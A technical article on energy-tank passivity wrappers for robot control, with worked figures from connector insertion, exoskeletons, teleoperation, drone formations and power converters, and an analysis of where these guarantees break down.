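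| Controller | Reached contact | Inserted the connector |
|---|---|---|
| PaCo-VLA | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Energy tank | 20 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Shield without the model | 16 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

No trial exceeded a force limit. PaCo-VLA and the shield without the model have the same wrapper, so PaCo-VLA's 16 additional insertions come from the model's proposals. The plain tank also did better than the shield without the model, which suggests that the shield alone doesn't help a robot insert connectors.

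Much of PaCo-VLA's advantage arose before the connector entered the socket. The energy-tank controller inserted 18 of the 20 connectors that reached contact, the same 90% rate as PaCo-VLA. The trials in which it reached contact may have been easier, but there is little sign that the model's compliance settings improved the insertion itself. The model seems to have mainly helped the arm reach the right place.

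PaCo-VLA's final sideways error averaged 0.18 mm, compared with about 0.62 mm for both other controllers. Another version of the paper gives the same averages and standard deviations to the third decimal, but reports only 10 trials per controller and an insertion depth of 4.5 mm instead of 16 mm of travel. Additional trials would almost certainly have changed these figures, so the published errors may cover only those 10 trials per controller. That version also reports that the program accepted 96.8% of the model's proposals and used the recovery schedule 2.7% of the time, which suggests that the first check rarely intervened in normal operation.

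In a separate test with a larger plug, an electric-vehicle charging gun, PaCo-VLA succeeded in 17 of 30 trials, while π0.5, which commanded the arm directly, succeeded in 4 of 30. The difference is clear, but the test doesn't show how much of it came from the shield, because it didn't include PaCo-VLA without its shield or π0.5 with one. A search found no independent replication of these results and no released code.

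## Exoskeletons, teleoperation and groups of robots connected to one another

PaCo-VLA's shield counts the energy added by changes in stiffness or mass, but not the energy added by a moving target. Other wrappers also cover only part of a machine's power, and the uncovered part matters more when the machine is strapped to a person, steered from a distance or linked to other robots. By the interconnection result, passive parts form a passive whole, but only if each part is passive at every port where it exchanges energy and the links between them add none.

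### One channel of a knee exoskeleton

A rehabilitation exoskeleton moves a patient's lower leg through an exercise and must cope with muscle spasms that push against it. *Offset-Free Patient-Torque Estimation for a Knee Rehabilitation Exoskeleton* (Cao, Tang and Li, 2026) simulates one whose motor drives the knee through a spring. The study used no hardware or patients, and its controller is an optimiser with a model of the leg, not a neural network.

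The controller's torque has two parts. A feedforward part, calculated from the model, makes up for the leg's inertia, friction and weight. A corrective part responds to tracking errors and to an estimate of the patient's own torque. The energy tank meters only the corrective part. With τ for the corrective torque, ω for the speed of the joint and T for the tank's level, the program calculates the power p = τ·ω in each time step Δt and updates

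- T ← T − p·Δt if p is positive
- T ← T + 0.8·|p|·Δt if p is negative

The program keeps the tank's energy level T between zero and a cap. If a command would take T below zero, the program scales the torque to use exactly the energy left.

One test started the tank at 0.05 J so that it would run out. The study's standard spasm is 15 N·m, and moving the knee against it at 0.5 radians per second takes 7.5 W, which would use up 0.05 J in about 7 ms. Over 8 s, the program scaled the torque 2,441 times, and the root-mean-square tracking error rose to 368.7 milliradians, or about 21 degrees. In the study's main test, the error was between 3 and 6 milliradians, depending on how often the controller updated, while a plain spring and damper with no estimate of the spasm reached 294 milliradians. If the two tests used the same disturbance, the controller with an empty tank did worse than the much simpler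 spring and damper.

Cao, Tang and Li state that the tank is "not a passivity certificate for the complete robot–human system". It leaves out the feedforward torque, the inner motor-control loop, communication delay and physical damping.

The feedforward torque alone can add energy. To cancel friction, it pushes in the direction of motion with 0.55 N·m for every radian per second, while the simulated joint's friction is only 0.50. This mismatch is deliberate, to make the model imperfect. At 1 radian per second, the feedforward adds 0.55 W and friction removes 0.50 W, so the joint gains 0.05 J in one second, as much as the tank held at the start of the depletion test. This energy doesn't pass through the tank. The corrective torque may well remove it by braking the joint, but the tank's balance doesn't guarantee this.

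The inner motor loop creates a second gap between metered and actual energy. In a more detailed simulation that modelled the spring and motor separately, the spring delivered a peak of 73.0 N·m although the command was limited to 60 N·m. At 1 radian per second, the extra 13 N·m is 13 W that a meter using the commanded torque would miss. The energy reading on the hoist was exact because the motor produced the torque used in the calculation.

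Another protective layer in the same controller, the optimiser's limits on torque, joint angle and speed, also failed when it was needed. When the torque limit was tight, the optimiser often could not satisfy all the limits at once. The program then used the command the optimiser would have chosen without limits, cut to the maximum torque, and the joint hit its mechanical stop at up to 8.11 radians per second. When the controller used the same estimate of the patient's torque but had only a torque cap throughout, the joint never reached the stop.

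### Two tanks on an arm exoskeleton

An arm exoskeleton has to help with movements that nobody has programmed. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *ATP*, address this with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to control 24 simulated muscles so that a simulated arm copies recorded human movements. While a person wears the exoskeleton, sensors measure the real arm's position, the simulated muscles reproduce the movement, and the program calculates the torque they exert at each joint. An optimiser smooths and limits this torque before it becomes the exoskeleton's target.

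A further controller makes the motors deliver the target torque to the arm. It draws on two energy tanks:

- The torque tank supplies the energy that the torque-tracking command adds to the joints.
- The observer tank covers errors in an estimate of the joints' motion. The controller computes this estimate with a small simulation, which control engineers also call an observer, although it doesn't measure passivity. The estimated velocity can add energy too.

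Each tank weakens its command smoothly as it runs low. If x is the fraction of the fade-out range that remains, the program multiplies the command by ½(1 − cos πx). The command has half its strength when half the range is left, and 15% when a quarter is left.

The network affects the motors only through the torque-tracking command, so the passivity argument holds whatever torque the network proposes. Chen and colleagues claim passivity for the whole port between exoskeleton and wearer, where power is interaction torque times joint velocity. Their storage function includes terms for the motors as well as the joints and both tanks, so the proof covers the inner loop, which the knee study leaves out.

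The broader claim also assumes that the controller's gains satisfy three inequalities, that the error in the friction estimate stays below a known bound, and that the model of the exoskeleton's mass and weight is exact. A separate stability theorem assumes that the wearer is passive, although muscles can supply energy for as long as the wearer keeps moving.

In a simulation of one joint, a surface moved back and forth against the exoskeleton. The joint gave out net energy in every cycle without the tanks, while with them it absorbed energy but tracked the target torque less accurately. On the real exoskeleton, three joints tracked their targets with average errors between 0.14 and 0.27 N·m. In one elbow test, the tank started nearly empty, and the exoskeleton only compensated for its own dynamics and friction. After about 14 s, the wearer pushed the joint in the direction it was turning.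 This refilled the tank, and the exoskeleton resumed delivering its target torque.

These tests show that the fallback works and that the wearer can end it. They also show a limit of passive assistance, since the energy for further help came from the person being helped. When the exoskeleton supports an arm's weight, it recovers on the way down most of the energy it supplies on the way up. It doesn't recover the energy it supplies to lift a box onto a shelf. Lifting a 5 kg box by 1 m takes 49 J, so an exoskeleton that supplies half of that loses about 25 J per box. Two boxes would use up a tank with 50 J above its reserve.

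In a study with five participants, the complete system reduced the activity of the main muscles by up to 48% compared with moving without the exoskeleton. But a supervisor would have to keep adding energy during long lifting shifts.

### A tank on the operator's side only

*LocoPilot* is a system for teaching a four-legged robot with an arm on its back. A person moves a leader arm, and the identical arm on the robot copies the movement. The system estimates the force on the robot's arm from its motion and motor currents, without a force sensor. The leader arm's motors reproduce that force in the operator's hand, scaled to the energy in a tank. The recorded movements then train a vision-language-action model.

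The tank limits only the force that the operator feels. Let P be the power that the reflected force would deliver to the hand, H the energy in the tank and T the length of a control step. The program multiplies the reflected force by

- α = 1 if P is zero or negative
- α = min(1, H/(T·P)) if P is positive

The tank loses the power α·P and gains the power that the leader arm's programmed damping absorbs. The kinetic energy of the leader arm plus the energy in the tank can therefore rise no faster than the operator puts energy in, which makes the leader arm passive at the handle. If the tank has 1 mJ left and the reflected force would deliver P = 2 W over a 2 ms step, the full force would take 4 mJ, so α is 1/4 and the operator feels a quarter of the force.

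This guarantee covers only the handle. The robot's arm follows the leader like a mass on a spring whose other end keeps moving, so its motors can add energy to whatever the arm touches. Lifting the 1.5 kg load from the tests by 30 cm takes 4.4 J, which the motors supply and the tank does not count. As in Ryu and Kim's teleoperation method, the handle can be passive while the remote arm is unstable.

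*LocoPilot* does not put a tank on the robot's side because it would change some of the commands while a person was demonstrating a task. The trained model later sends its commands through the same controllers, which *LocoPilot* keeps identical in both cases so that the demonstrations match what the robot will do on its own.

The force estimate can be wrong without upsetting the energy balance. It leaves out the acceleration of the robot's body, so it includes a false force when the body pitches. The designers calculated from 3.4 hours of recordings that this false force averaged 2.47 N. In a tabletop test, the estimate was off by 1.27 N when the arm moved freely and by 2.25 N when it held the 1.5 kg load, about 15% of the load's weight.

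The tank's energy balance uses the torque sent to the leader arm and that arm's measured speed, not the true force on the robot. If the false force of 2.47 N reached the operator in full and pushed along the hand's motion at 0.1 m/s, it would deliver 0.25 W, and the tank would lose energy at the same rate. If this continued, the tank would run down and the program would weaken real forces along with false ones. The operator would lose feedback, but the handle would stay passive. The same would be true if a neural network estimated the force, provided that the leader arm's motors produced the commanded torque.

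Nothing in this arrangement protects people from the trained model. When the model takes over, the leader arm, its control loop and the tank are no longer in use, so the tank never metered the energy that the learned policy put out. The team fine-tuned MolmoAct2, an openly released model, on 258 demonstrations and judged by eye how well it picked up and placed a cube. It managed the simplest cases, but when the target was out of view, the robot sometimes carried the cube in the wrong direction.

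### How a delayed link creates energy

Suppose an operator's handle sends its velocity to a remote arm and the arm sends back the force it meets, with a delay of 0.1 s each way. The operator moves the handle 1 cm in 0.1 s and stops. The remote arm then moves 1 cm and pushes a box against a steady resistance of 20 N, which takes 0.2 J. The hand does no work, because no force comes back while it is moving and it is already still when the 20 N arrives. The hand and the box are both passive, yet 0.2 J has left the link and none has entered it. The operator can draw the handle back and repeat the movement, and the link will supply another 0.2 J each time.

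One remedy is to treat energy as travelling through the link. *Passivity-based control for haptic teleoperation of a legged manipulator* (2021) places one tank at the operator's end and one at the robot's end. Each tank can send only energy it holds, and the balance includes energy in transit. If the operator's side sends 0.2 J, the program deducts it at once but adds it to the robot's tank only on arrival. A delay therefore makes the robot wait, and a lost message leaves the total too low, which is safe. In the example, the robot's tank would have to hold 0.2 J before its arm could push the box by 1 cm.

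Another remedy changes what the two ends send. Instead of a force F and a velocity v, each side combines them into

u = (F + b·v)/√(2b) and w = (F − b·v)/√(2b),

where b is a positive constant. The power F·v then equals ½u² − ½w². One end sends u and the other sends w, and because a square is never negative, each signal carries a non-negative amount of energy through the link. A constant delay can only store this energy for a while. Engineers call this the scattering transformation, and *Passivity-Based Decentralized Control of Multi-Robot Systems With Delays Using Control Barrier Functions* cites work that used it to keep a network of robots and a human operator passive under constant delays.

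### Robots that join and leave a group

The links between robots in a group can also change while the group is moving. Robots often keep a formation by having each pair of neighbours move as though a spring connected them. This spring is passive as long as it stays in place, because it returns only the energy the robots put into it. The group can lose passivity when the program removes a spring and later puts it back.

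Suppose a virtual spring with a stiffness of 10 N/m and a rest length of 2 m connects two drones. If they disconnect when they are 2 m apart, the spring holds no energy. If they then drift to 3 m apart and the program reconnects them, the new spring is stretched by 1 m and holds 5 J that neither drone supplied. If each drone weighs 1 kg and the spring pulls them together, each reaches 2.2 m/s. Repeating the sequence adds 5 J every time, much as stiffening a robot arm's spring at each end of a swing adds energy.

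The two drones' tanks can supply this energy. Before the link starts, the program withdraws 5 J from them, so the total energy doesn't rise. If the tanks hold only 3 J between them, the program has to delay the link until damping has refilled them or the drones are closer. At 2.7 m, the spring would need only 2.45 J. Removing a stretched spring is always safe because it lowers the total energy, although the program could also return the spring's energy to the tanks.

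A virtual spring pulls equally on both robots, but many useful behaviours need unequal forces. For example, a link might pull a following drone forward with 5 N and exert no force on the leader. At 1 m/s, it delivers 5 W to the follower and takes no power from the leader. Riggio, Fantuzzi and Secchi (2018), in *On the Use of Energy Tanks for Multi-Robot Interconnection*, use tanks to allow any dynamic coupling between two passive systems while keeping the pair passive, and tested the method in simulations and experiments. In the drone example, 20 J in the tank would sustain the link for 4 s, so a one-sided link that runs all day would need a constant supply of energy.

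Franchi, Robuffo Giordano and colleagues (2011), in *A Passivity-Based Decentralized Approach for the Bilateral Teleoperation*, applied passivity methods to a fleet of drones that one person steers. The drones can split up and join freely while the whole system stays passive, even in contact with unknown passive obstacles. Franchi, Secchi and colleagues (2012), in *Bilateral teleoperation of groups of mobile robots with time-varying topology*, considered links between robots that change because the robots lose sight of each other, data gets lost or the task requires it. They proved that the system remains stable, ran simulations with a human operator and a mixed group of flying and ground robots, and flew four real quadrotors.

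Cristofaro, Giunta and Robuffo Giordano (2022), in *Fault-tolerant formation control of passive multi-agent systems using energy tanks*, consider a group of robots in which one fails. The remaining robots detect the fault, change the pattern of links and use energy tanks to form the new links passively. Cristofaro and colleagues tested the method in simulation.

A tank that is often empty would keep the group from re-forming. According to *Passivity-Based Decentralized Control of Multi-Robot Systems With Delays Using Control Barrier Functions*, earlier tank methods add damping to keep the tank from running out. A drone flying at 2 m/s with 1 N·s/m of extra damping collects 4 W but faces 2 N of additional drag. More flexible links therefore tend to make the group slower to respond.

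These experiments used small groups of robots with controllers that follow known formulas, and none used a trained policy. The energy argument does not depend on the formula, so it would also apply to learned formation control if the program measured the energy flowing through each robot's port and withdrew energy for every new link. Four quadrotors have at most six links between them, but the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of robots, and so does the number of withdrawals that the programs have to coordinate.

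### What one hundred safe budgets add up to

When passive systems are connected through passive links, the group is also passive. The members' stored energies add up, and so do their energy budgets. For example, 100 robots with a budget of 5 J each can together give out at most 500 J more than they take in.

The proof does not rule out all of that energy ending up in one robot. Suppose 99 robots each put their 5 J into a virtual spring attached to a 100th robot, and all the springs pull in the same direction at once. The 100th robot can gain 495 J from the springs and 5 J from its own tank. If it weighs 1 kg, it reaches nearly 32 m/s, compared with 3.2 m/s on a single 5 J budget, even though each wrapper would show its own robot within budget.

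Such a concentration would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance, and friction would remove some of the energy on the way. But robots that run copies of the same policy may react to the same event in the same way, so their pushes could line up without anyone planning it.

Dividing a 5 J budget among 100 robots gives each only 0.05 J, enough to lift a 1 kg drone by 5 mm. *Two-Layer-Based Multiarms Bilateral Teleoperation Architecture* (Minelli, Piccinelli and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a shared tank for several remotely steered arms, with a passivity layer that also handles communication delays. A shared tank of 5 J limits the whole group to 5 J, but one robot can use it all and leave none for the others. The robots also need an up-to-date reading of the tank's level. If two of them each read 5 J and withdraw it before learning of the other's withdrawal, the group has spent 10 J.

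Limiting each robot's kinetic energy would address the concentration directly. Benzi and colleagues' tank for collision limits uses a damper to remove energy that an outside push adds to an arm. If every robot had such a damper and a 5 J limit, the last robot in the example would have to dissipate the 495 J as it arrived. Its motors would need enough braking force to do this, whereas a tank on the robot's own commands never requires that force.

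The energy in the links between robots also needs a limit. One hundred robots can form 4,950 pairs, so if every new link came with 5 J of its own, the total could reach 24,750 J, far more than the robots' budgets. Withdrawing the energy for each link from the robots' tanks keeps the total at 500 J, however many links form.

### Signals that do not multiply to power

Force and velocity are convenient to meter because their product is power and both are zero when nothing happens. Voltage and current also multiply to power, so a wrapper could in principle meter a power converter, which changes one voltage into another. But a power grid delivers energy all the time, and its stability depends on how voltage and current vary around their normal values.

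A converter that draws a constant 4 kW from a 400 V supply takes 10 A. If the voltage drops to 380 V, the converter raises its current to about 10.5 A to keep the power constant. A meter on actual power reads 4 kW absorbed throughout, so it detects no problem. Yet the voltage has changed by −20 V and the current by about +0.5 A, and the product of these changes is about −10 W, so the converter is active when measured by deviations. It can make the supply line oscillate because it draws more current when the voltage is low.

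A tank could instead track deviations from the normal voltage and current, but it would need the correct normal values. If the load rises to 6 kW, for example, the supply might settle at 390 V and 15.4 A. If the tank still uses the old values of 400 V and 10 A, the product of the deviations is a steady −54 W, which would empty a 100 J tank in under two seconds even though nothing is oscillating. A robot arm doesn't have this problem because its reference is zero velocity whatever it touches.

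In a line of cars, each car measures the distance to the car ahead and adjusts its speed, but the car ahead feels no force in return, so the terms that cancel between a robot and its environment don't cancel here. If each driver or learned driving policy slows 10% more than the car in front, a 1 m/s dip in the first car's speed grows to 6.7 m/s by the twenty-first car. An energy tank at each car's wheels would not prevent this, because every car is braking, which removes energy.

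A price is even further removed from power. If a battery's controller responds to an electricity price, the price times the battery's power is an amount of money per hour. These amounts still cancel, because whatever the battery earns, someone else pays, and Willems's general theory would allow a storage function in units of money. But a wall can't return more energy than it has absorbed, while no physical law stops a market from paying out more than it has taken in, so there would be little reason to assume that the unknown partner is passive. Limiting the battery's earnings also doesn't limit how violently its power swings.

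The same difficulty arises inside a robot when one controller sends set-points (target values) to another. *LocoPilot* trains a model that outputs 11 numbers: three body velocities, the body's pitch, six joint angles and the gripper opening. None of these is paired with a force at that point in the system, so a wrapper there cannot calculate power and add it up over time. The wrapper would have to sit further down, at the leg and arm motors, where power is torque times joint speed.
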